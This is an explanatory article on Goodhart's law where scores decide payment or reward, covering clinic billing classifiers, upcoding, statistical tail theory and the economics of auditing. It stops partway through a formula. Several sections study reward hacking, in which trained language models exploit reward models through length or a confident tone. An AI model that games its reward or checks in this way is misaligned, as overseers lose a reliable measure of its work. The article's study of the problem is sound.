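# Goodhart's law in machine-learning systems whose scores decide payment or reward

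## How a measured score becomes something worth gaming

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people use the measure as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s, and is now applied to schools, hospitals, police work and the training of artificial intelligence. Many machine-learning systems (programs that derive their rules from examples) produce a score or label that can trigger a payment or reward. A hospital sends a bill, a software vendor collects a fee, or a model in training receives the numerical reward that shapes its later behaviour. Because the score stands in for something harder to measure, whoever benefits from a higher score can gain without serving its intended purpose.

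Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives some everyday examples of proxies: test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. Proxies let people make decisions when what they value is too complicated to measure, so Neth does not treat using them as a mistake in itself. Any harm comes from how hard someone then optimizes the proxy.

### One visit, one score

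Suppose that a health insurer pays a clinic $100 for an ordinary visit and $150 for a complex one (the figures in this example are invented). The insurer's goal is to pay more when the doctor's work was harder. Nobody can observe that difficulty without being in the room, so a model scores the doctor's note from 0 to 1. The score is the proxy, the measured quantity that takes the place of the goal. A visit counts as complex if it scores at least 0.60, which is the threshold. The model and its threshold together form a classifier, which assigns each input to a category.

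Now put the goal on the same scale. Write *G* for the true difficulty of the visit and *M* for the score. The discrepancy is the difference between them:

discrepancy = *M* − *G*

A visit with a true difficulty *G* of 0.50 and a score of 0.55 has a discrepancy of 0.05, and the clinic earns $100. Then the doctor, or the software that drafts the note, adds a paragraph listing three stable conditions that nobody treated that day. Every statement in the paragraph may be true, but it raises the score to 0.65 and the clinic earns $150. The visit was no harder, so *G* is still 0.50 and the discrepancy has tripled to 0.15.

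The temptation to pad a note is greatest when it scores just below the 0.60 threshold, provided that the extra $50 outweighs the trouble and the risk of a penalty. This is because a note that scores 0.20 would need a lot of padding to reach the threshold, and one that scores 0.80 needs none.

Optimisation pressure is how hard training, selection or human effort pushes the proxy up. Selection is the easiest of these to overlook. A clinic that tries three note-drafting products and keeps the one that records the most complex visits has put pressure on the score, although nobody there has altered a note. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give a formal model in which a regulator cannot see the goal, so it admits only cases whose proxy value reaches a threshold *c*. That rule creates selection pressure before anyone reacts to it. They add that the importance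 of such effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so they regard artificial intelligence as an especially critical case.

The extra $50 is a side payment, which here means money or reward that a party collects because of the measured value, whether or not the visit met the goal. Game theorists use the term more narrowly for a transfer between players outside the rules of the game, as when one player pays another to make a particular move. The clinic's $50 would not count in that sense because it comes from the insurer's own rules.

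### Where the law came from

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, expecting that this would let them control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart acknowledges in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his conference paper, on British monetary management, as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

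Goodhart describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Chance could also explain part of the decline he observed. When a bank picks the measure with the steadiest record, that record is partly luck, so the measure would tend to become less steady even if nobody changed their behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant count this statistical effect as one of four variants of the law.

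Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had been working towards a similar conclusion. He held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more that indicator attracts corruption and distorts the process it was meant to monitor. He conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference, and Manheim and Garrabrant think his law arguably has precedence.

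Two of Campbell's anecdotes concern rewards. In Texarkana, schools hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid them according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. In Chicago, officials took elaborate precautions with the vote count and very few with the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought this was because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. If he was right, the stakes attached to a number can matter more than the safeguards around it, though comparing two statistics in one city cannot establish that.

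The management paper *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects cases in which an organisation rewards one kind of behaviour but wants another. For example, universities hope for good teaching but reward publication. A professor who neglects teaching is responding sensibly to that reward, even when the publication count is accurate. Kerr traces many such arrangements to a fascination with simple, quantifiable standards.

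Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, later wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The version most people now quote as Goodhart's law appeared a year afterwards in Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own wording is more exact in one respect, because he spoke of a regularity, which is a relationship between two things. In the 1970s, the relationship between money and income failed. Similarly, the padded visit note does mention more conditions, and the model registers them correctly, but the connection between a long list of conditions and a hard visit has weakened.

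### Who can push the score

Goodhart saw that distortion could come from both the people subject to a target and the authorities who set it. The people subject to it change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities want to show that they have met the target they announced, so they may overlook manipulation by others. In machine learning, the system that produces the output can also adapt, so three parties have some way to raise the score.

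A model can also learn to game a score during training. If a developer rewards a note-drafting model whenever a classifier labels its note complex, training will favour longer lists of conditions. Developers of language models commonly take the reward from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a typical course of events. Early in training, a high reward goes with real quality. Stronger optimisation then moves the model towards outputs unlike those used to train the reward model, where superficial features such as length or a confident tone come to dominate the score.

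The people who supply a classifier's inputs can change them to get a better label, and researchers call the study of this behavior strategic classification. For example, a doctor who learns that the classifier gives weight to the number of diagnoses can record every old complaint in the patient's chart. Almost fifty years after the Sydney remark, Goodhart returned to his law in this setting in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In the paper, a statistician fits a prediction formula to honest historical data and publishes it. The next group of people know the formula and alter their data, at some cost to themselves, to raise their predicted values.

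The statistician in that model wants accurate predictions, but the owner of a real classifier may not. A vendor who earns a share of the clinic's extra billing can lower the threshold from 0.60 to 0.55, which moves some visits into a different category even though the notes are the same. Kerr makes a related point that some reward systems that look like blunders may have been producing the behaviour the payer wanted all along, whatever the payer claimed to want. The direction of the pressure also depends on who owns the classifier. An insurer would save money by raising the threshold, at the expense of doctors who treat difficult patients.

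Keeping the three apart is useful because a check on one can miss the others. An auditor who compares the notes with recordings of the visits would find the doctor's padding. But if the vendor had moved the threshold, the auditor would find nothing wrong with the notes and would need the classifier's settings and their history to see the change.

### Gaming a specification, hacking a reward, inflating a bill

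Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Both people and machines can do it. The Texarkana contractors defended themselves by arguing that the agreed goal was, by definition, improvement on that one test. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a trained system that raises its reward while the intended outcome stays the same or gets worse.

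Usage in the field is looser than these definitions suggest. Wang and colleagues list specification gaming among several terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or close to it. They also report a stricter formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which optimising the imperfect proxy must reduce expected performance on the true objective. The choice of definition matters in borderline cases, such as a model that learns to write answers twice as long but no better. This is reward hacking in the looser sense, because the reward went up and the answers did not improve, but it meets the strict definition only if readers count the extra length as a loss.

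Reward hacking and inflated billing both arise from a gap between proxy and goal, combined with pressure on the proxy. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to compression. Human aims have many dimensions and a reward has one, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. In their example, a flawed evaluator cannot tell a valid proof from a fabricated argument. (They write the gap as goal minus proxy, so its sign is the reverse of the discrepancy above.) In the clinic, a hard visit with a brief note and an easy visit with a padded one can likewise both score 0.65, because the classifier's only input is the note.

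Training and billing differ first in who optimises the score. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever raised the reward. The developer who runs the algorithm usually wants to achieve the underlying goal and gains little if only the proxy improves. In billing, the insurer wants the goal achieved but the clinic keeps the money, so the party best placed to notice inflated scores may also profit from them.

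Reward hacking also differs from upcoding in that it requires no intention, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and the developer may not know it has happened. Upcoding means billing under a code that pays more than the care or condition warrants. A doctor may do it deliberately, or may sign a note worded by a template without thinking about the price. Bills can also rise for innocent reasons. If doctors used to leave real work out of their notes, the old scores were too low, and fuller notes would make the bills both higher and more accurate, so a rise in visits billed as complex is not by itself evidence of gaming.

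In the United States, the False Claims Act makes people liable for knowingly presenting false claims for payment to the federal government, and a payer who finds that a label was wrong can often seek to recover the money (a clawback). Nobody can sue a model over its training reward, but a developer who discovers the hack can change the reward and retrain the model or return to an earlier copy. Legal incentives have a similar problem, as Kerr points out. American whistleblowers can collect up to thirty per cent of the amount of a fraud, so an employee who knows of one has a reason to let it grow before reporting it.

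A single product can also involve both a training reward and a payment. For example, a vendor might train a note-drafting model on a reward that happens to favour longer lists of diagnoses, and a clinic might buy the model and bill from its notes. The model learns to exploit the reward during training, months before the clinic is paid. A statute that depends on what somebody knew is hard to apply here, because the vendor may never have looked at the bills and the doctor may never have heard of the reward.

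### Errors that follow the money

Every classifier makes mistakes, and they need not favour anyone. But the usual measure of a classifier's quality, the share of labels it gets right, doesn't show whom the mistakes favour, if anyone. At the invented prices above, the clinic would bill $110,000 for 1,000 visits, 800 ordinary and 200 complex, if every visit were labelled correctly.

| Pattern of error | Ordinary visits billed as complex | Complex visits billed as ordinary | Labels correct | Total bill |
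|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cancel out | 40 | 40 | 92% | $110,000 |
| Same 5% error rate for both kinds of visit | 40 | 10 | 95% | $111,500 |
| Mistakes lean towards payment | 70 | 10 | 92% | $113,000 |

The first and last rows have identical accuracy, but the insurer pays $3,000 more in the last. In the middle row, the classifier treats both kinds of visit alike and nobody has tampered with it, yet the insurer still overpays by $1,500 because there are more ordinary visits to misclassify. A lean towards the higher price is therefore weak evidence of gaming. It is stronger evidence if the lean appears once money depends on the label, grows as people learn how the classifier works, or changes when the price changes.

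Errors can drift in this way without anyone lying. Kerr describes an insurance company that judged its claims staff partly by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid too little but mostly kept quiet when it paid too much, so this measure of accuracy missed most overpayments. The physician's statement often did not show which of two operations the surgeon had performed, and asking would have slowed down a department that also had to pay claims within two days. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", and staff drifted towards overpaying.

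Kerr's second case is closer to paid labelling. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed experts examined elderly and disabled people to decide whether they were competent to manage their own affairs. A psychiatrist earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence, though the examination was the same. Of the 598 proceedings that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 (about 95 per cent) ended in a verdict of incapacity. Kerr plainly expects the reader to conclude that the fees influenced the findings. But families and officials may bring such proceedings mainly when the incapacity is already obvious, in which case a very high rate would be correct whatever the fee. Separating the two explanations would require the rate from a similar county that paid a flat fee, or from Broward before and after a change in fees, and Kerr gives neither.

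## Statistical theory: when selecting on a proxy stops serving the goal

Broward County paid its examiners more for one finding than for the other. But a score can be misleading even if nobody has a stake in the result, because a high score is partly luck. Theorists have found that the harm this luck can cause depends less on the score's overall accuracy than on how large its rarest errors are.

### Four ways for a score to fail

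Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four variants by cause. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest scores also means choosing cases that the measure happened to overrate. Suppose an insurer gives a bonus to the clinics with the highest average scores. Some winners treat difficult patients, while others had notes that the classifier overrated that year, so the winners as a group will probably score lower the following year. Manheim and Garrabrant think no choice of measure can avoid this, since every inexact measure has some error.

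The extremal variant appears when a score reaches values far outside the range in which anybody checked it. For example, a developer may find that, among notes of 200 to 600 words, longer notes tend to come from harder visits. The classifier then applies the same rule to a 3,000-word note that is mostly pasted-in old records. Here the developer's model was too simple for the new range. In other cases, the relationship itself changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so its highest readings no longer match the damage the wind does.

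In the causal variant, the person who relies on the measure intervenes and breaks its connection to the goal. If a hospital notices that hard visits have long lists of diagnoses, it may require every doctor to complete a full list. The length of the list then no longer separates hard visits from easy ones, even though nobody has cheated. This can happen to someone who understood the original data perfectly. For example, a builder with an accurate map of wind speeds can put up so many windmills that the wind changes and the map is out of date.

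The adversarial variant involves a second party with different aims. The padded visit note is one example. Another is the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India in which British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. An adversary can also profit without any reward from the person who chose the measure. For example, a software vendor who knows that hospitals keep the highest-scoring note templates can put the features it earns money from into the long templates, which score well. The hospitals then spread those features by keeping the templates.

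The variants often occur together. A doctor who pads a note has an adversarial motive, changes the score without changing the visit, and may push the note to a length not found in the classifier's training data.

### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional variant has the simplest mathematics. Write ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the discrepancy, so that

*M* = *G* + ξ

Suppose difficulty is measured relative to the average visit, in units that give *G* a variance of 1. Suppose also that the discrepancy follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.5 and is independent of *G*, so hard and easy visits get the same kinds of error. The variance of the score *M* is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The best prediction of the goal is the score times the covariance of *G* and *M* (which is 1) divided by the variance of *M*, giving *M*/1.25.

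A visit that scores 3 therefore has an expected difficulty of 3/1.25 = 2.4, and the other 0.6 is luck. About 95 per cent of visits that score 3 have a difficulty between 1.5 and 3.3. A visit that scores 4 has an expected difficulty of 3.2. Anyone who takes the scores at face value will overestimate the difficulty of the selected visits, but a higher score still means a harder visit on average. An insurer that knows the ratio can correct for the overestimate by reducing every score by a fifth.

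El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether *M* and *G* stay correlated within the top fraction α of scores as selection becomes stricter. In the normal case the correlation fades towards zero, because the highest scores differ little from one another while the luck behind them varies as much as ever. The ranking within the group therefore carries little information, but the group's average difficulty still rises each time the threshold does.

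The correlation within the selected group also fades extremely slowly. Let ε be the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all cases, then ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), so a correlation of 0.99 gives an ε of about 0.14. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation within the selected group persists until α falls to roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). For ρ = 0.99, that is about 2 in 100 billion, far stricter than any selection a hospital or insurer could carry out.

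### Why the tail matters more than the correlation

The tail of an error distribution describes how quickly large errors become rare. In a normal distribution, they become rare very fast. A power law has a much heavier tail, because doubling the size of an error divides its probability by the same factor however large the error already is.

An easy visit needs a larger error than a hard visit to pass the same threshold. With normal errors, raising the threshold removes a larger share of the easy visits than of the hard ones, so selection keeps working. Exponential errors have a lighter tail than a power law. With these errors, once the threshold is above the highest possible goal value, raising it removes the same share of visits at every level of difficulty, so the mix of visits stops changing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, meaning that more selection is useless but does no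 harm.

With power-law errors, raising the threshold eventually removes a larger share of the hard visits than of the easy ones. If the goal runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 100, a hard visit needs an error of at least 99 to pass and an easy one needs at least 100, which is almost as likely. The average goal among the selected visits then falls back towards the average for all visits. This is strong Goodhart, in which more selection harms the goal.

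Among the visits selected, a higher score can even indicate a lower goal value. In one power law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use, errors above a large value *x* exceed it by about two-thirds of *x* on average. If the threshold is 3, a visit with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and those that pass have an average score of 4.3. A visit with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 3, and those that pass have an average score of 5.

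The same thing can happen with a fault that looks minor. Suppose that the true difficulties of 100,000 visits are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A classifier scores 99,900 notes perfectly, but a formatting fault adds 12 points to the other 100, which are a random mix of easy and hard visits. The correlation between score and difficulty is 0.99. The last column of the table swaps the fault for normal errors with the same variance, and therefore the same correlation. (All the figures are invented.)

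| Visits selected by score | Average difficulty, rare large fault | Average difficulty, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 10% | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Top 3% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Top 1% | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Top 0.2% | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 5.0 | 9.9 |

With the fault, stricter selection helps until about the top 3 per cent and then does harm. The hundred highest scores all belong to the hundred faulty notes, whose average difficulty is no better than that of a random draw. These hundred notes barely change the correlation, because it averages over all 100,000 visits. Selecting further within the hundred would help again, because every fault adds the same 12 points. Under a power law, there are always larger errors further out.

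For heavy-tailed discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang propose, as a rule of thumb, selecting no fraction smaller than about ε, which shrinks as the correlation between proxy and goal rises. The limit is the top 14 per cent at a correlation of 0.99 and just under half at 0.9. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. At a correlation of 0.99, the limits for normal and heavy-tailed errors differ by a factor of about seven billion. The clinic that kept the best of three note-drafting products selected the top third, which is within the heavy-tailed limit at that correlation, but a developer who keeps the best of a thousand candidate models selects the top 0.1 per cent, which is far outside it.

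The 14 per cent figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate from a model in which the goal has a ceiling and the discrepancy follows a power law. It leaves out a constant that depends on the exact shape of the tail. The goal's tail also matters. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, a very high score usually reflects real merit, and the proxy gets better under strict selection. If both have heavy tails but the discrepancy's is heavier, selection still causes harm, but only when it is much stricter. In one such calculation, with ε equal to 1/256, the harm began at around the top one in four million.

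In their worst case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang let the error depend on the goal. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst, so stricter selection drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly past viewing shapes a user's tastes. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate settings. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while another setting would have scored 56,539 on the goal. They do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how feedback between an algorithm and its users can produce heavy-tailed errors.

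### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a convenient assumption and often a false one. A doctor has more reason to pad the note of an easy visit than of a hard one, so the discrepancy depends on the difficulty. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For a normally distributed goal with variance *a*, a normally distributed discrepancy with variance *b* and a covariance of *c* between them, they find that the expected goal above a high threshold *m* is approximately

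*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, the multiplier is the 0.8 from the earlier example. If harder visits tend to get more generous errors, with *c* = 0.25, it falls to 0.71. If the classifier tends to overrate easy visits and underrate hard ones, with *c* = −0.25, it rises to exactly 1 and no discount is needed. Such a classifier narrows the spread of scores, so only a very hard visit can get a very high score.

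Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which keeps the multiplier positive. Without that assumption, the multiplier can be negative. With *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, for example, it is −0.25, and the highest scores go to visits that are easier than average. Heavy padding of easy visits could produce this pattern, so a proxy can become harmful even when no error has a heavy tail.

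The 2025 paper calls the ordinary case, with normal distributions, benign Goodhart, because the goal keeps improving even as the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the winners. It reserves "strong" for cases in which the goal falls to its minimum. Some of what the 2024 paper called strong Goodhart, where the average goal falls back to that of the whole population, therefore counts as weak in the 2025 paper.

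Their heavy-tailed example complicates the advice to worry most about the heaviest tails. In it, cases with low goal values tend to have large errors, and as the threshold *m* rises, the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *b* now describes the tail's shape and a larger *b* means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4 when *b* is 3 and by 16 when *b* is 5. This single constructed example is enough to refute any general claim that a lighter tail is safer.

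### Proxies for a system that chooses its own actions

So far the optimiser has only picked from a pile of finished cases. A model in training chooses actions, and its developer would like to know whether raising its reward could ever make the true result worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a precise question about policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

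*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value never lowers that of the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Small changes in the rooms' values can also matter. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above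 the kitchen alone.

Unhackable proxies are very rare once a system can randomise. Suppose that a proxy and the true reward never disagree about which of two policies is better, and that neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both and another is worst on both. The system can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between them, and changing the weight moves both rewards smoothly from worst to best.

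Suppose a third policy earns as much proxy reward as a coin that picks the best policy 30 per cent of the time, and as much true reward as a coin that picks it 70 per cent of the time. A 50 per cent coin then earns more proxy reward than the third policy but less true reward, so the two rewards disagree. To rule out such disagreements, the two percentages must match for every policy, so the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument to extend this to policies that toss a fresh coin at every step. The result also holds if the developer considers only policies that already earn nearly the maximum proxy reward.

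If the system has a finite list of policies that do not all behave identically, as when a clinic chooses among three products, some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, but it may be hard to find.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a disagreement between the proxy and the true reward even if it would never arise in training. In one of their examples, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward, but no robot will learn to do this while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked in practice. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies for simulated tasks such as traffic control, and by Skalse and colleagues' count only five led to reward hacking.

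Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on cases drawn from the base policy's behaviour, which excludes absurd proxies. Reward hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy reward does worse than the base policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The two definitions can classify the same training run differently. If a model's true quality starts at 60, climbs to 80 and ends at 70 while its proxy reward keeps rising to its maximum, the proxy is hackable under Skalse's definition, but no hacking has occurred under Laidlaw's, because 70 is still better than 60.

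### What an objective leaves out

Many proxies fail because they leave out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's objective. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their example is a system that ranks online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and measures total value as the sum of the four. The squares of the four values cannot sum to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Suppose (with invented starting values) that revenue and engagement begin at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the system's objective includes only revenue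 and engagement, it raises them by reducing the other two. The total rises at first, peaking at 20 when all four values equal 5. The system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are zero. By then the objective has risen steadily from 2 to 14.1, but the total has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any objective that omits an attribute a person cares about eventually leaves that person arbitrarily badly off. One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns. The other is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains. The second condition limits the result in practice. A note-drafting model does damage when it sacrifices readability for completeness,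 but an unreadable note can do only limited harm to a clinic.

There are two ways to avoid this problem in the model. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable objective ensures that each gain in the proxy also serves the goal. Alternatively, the person can replace the objective at short intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world only slightly between updates.

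### When a less capable optimiser does better

The robot in the ranking example did good work for a while, which suggests that a poor objective might be acceptable if the agent pursuing it is less capable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. They compare an agent that acts at random, knowing nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, with one that understands the world thoroughly and pursues an arbitrary objective. The first is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays down. The second may change the world drastically. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold set between the values of these two agents' results.

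Their first theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's wishes a safe objective must contain:

bits required ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The division by *p* reflects the need for fallbacks, since the agent may be unable to reach any one safe outcome and the designer must therefore describe many. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might need millions or billions of them.

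How alarming this is depends on the numbers. In Marklund and colleagues' toy version of the problem, suppose that 1 outcome in 100 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the safety threshold is 0.5. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would still be very large.

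Their result on limited capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that is penalised for departing from its harmless starting behaviour. A parameter λ sets the weight of proxy reward against that penalty, so a small λ keeps the agent close to where it began. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some λ above zero will make the agent do better than it would by acting blindly, provided that the equally promising starting policies sometimes differ in true value, so that choosing between them can matter. Developers already restrain optimisation in similar ways, by stopping training early or penalising drift from an earlier model. But the theorem only establishes that a useful combination exists. It does not show how to find λ, or that a proxy already in use is suitable, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny.

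### Applying the theorems to a deployed system

The tail theorems treat optimisation as filtering a fixed population of cases to keep those above a threshold. This describes an insurer choosing clinics by last year's scores fairly well, but training creates new behaviour, and doctors who learn how a classifier works write different notes. In the latter two cases, the distribution of errors after optimisation may be very different from the one measured beforehand. The policy theorems establish whether a bad policy exists, but they establish little about how likely a particular training method is to reach it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether their results cover a model whose parameters no longer change after training, because such a model is not explicitly maximising anything.

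A score between 0 and 1 cannot have an infinite tail, so the limits in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems never strictly apply to the visit classifier. This is only partly reassuring, because the formatting fault in the table also had a maximum size, and selection still did harm well before it reached the top 0.1 per cent.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Finding it would require knowing the tails of the distributions of both the goal and the discrepancy, and for a general-purpose AI system the goal is human preferences that nobody can write down. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for such systems and that developers need a firm limit on optimisation. Their claim about the breaking point is hard to dispute, but the conclusion that strong Goodhart is a plausible default relies on a further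 argument that errors can grow along any of the many dimensions an objective leaves unconstrained. That argument is reasonable, but none of the theorems proves it.

Billing is easier to handle in this respect because an auditor can check notes against recordings of the visits, but the result depends heavily on which recordings the auditor chooses. In the example with the formatting fault, an auditor who checked 500 random notes would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing all 100 faulty ones, and would probably conclude that the classifier was almost perfect. An auditor who checked the 100 highest-scoring notes would find that all of them were faulty.

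## Economic theory: what a party paid on the score will do

An auditor who starts with the highest scores can find faults that nobody intended. But the clinic or vendor that owns a classifier can also set its threshold to maximize profit. The most profitable threshold depends on how often auditors check the labels and how large a fine they impose.

### Where a profit-seeking owner sets the threshold

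In a new example, labelling a visit complex adds $40 to the bill. Write *p* for the probability that a particular visit really is complex. For each wrong complex label, the owner expects to lose *K*, which is the chance of an audit multiplied by the fine. The owner collects the $40 either way and has a probability of 1 − *p* of being wrong, so the complex label pays when

40 > (1 − *p*) × *K*

or, rearranged, when

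*p* > 1 − 40/*K*

The table applies this formula to 1,000 visits whose probabilities run evenly from 0 to 1, so 500 of them are complex. The fine is $8,000, and audits always detect a wrong label. (The figures are invented.)

| Chance of audit | *K* | Threshold | Billed as complex | Ordinary visits billed as complex | Complex visits billed as ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 | 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 405 |
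| 1% | $80 | 0.5 | 500 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.625% | $50 | 0.2 | 800 | 320 | 20 |
| 0.5% or less | $40 or less | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |

The labels are most accurate when *K* is $80, twice the extra payment. A much larger penalty makes the owner so cautious that doctors lose money on hundreds of difficult visits. If the chance of an audit falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the owner labels every visit complex, so the label carries no information.

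A better classifier can reduce the harm, but it does not change the threshold. When *K* is $50, the owner overbills any ordinary visit with a *p* between 0.2 and 1. If a better classifier gave every ordinary visit a *p* of 0.05, the owner would bill them all correctly. But when *K* is $40 or less, the owner profits from calling every visit complex even if the classifier is perfect.

Clawbacks alone do not solve this. If the owner only has to repay the $40 after a failed audit, *K* is $40 multiplied by the chance of an audit, so it can never exceed $40. The penalty has to be larger than the overpayment, and much larger if audits are rare.

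The same reasoning applies to an owner who profits from refusing care. Medicare's WISeR contracts, for example, pay technology vendors a share of the spending they avert. If the owner earns $40 for each refusal and loses an expected $50 for each wrong one, refusing is profitable on average whenever the chance that the care was justified is below 80 per cent.

The formula assumes that the owner cares only about expected income. A hospital or clinic will behave as if *K* were higher if it fears for its reputation, or lower if it expects to blame its software.

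### Effort moves to what the payer measures

The threshold formula takes each visit and its note as fixed. But a doctor with ten minutes can spend them on the note or on the patient, and only the note affects the bill. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model this kind of choice in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where an employer wants several kinds of effort from a worker but can measure only some of them.

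Their opening example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could drill the basic skills on the test.

Suppose that an employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all. If the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for task 1 is

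*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on task 1 and task 2, respectively. *C*₂₂ is how quickly further work on task 2 becomes harder for the worker. *C*₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and it is negative if work on one makes the other easier.

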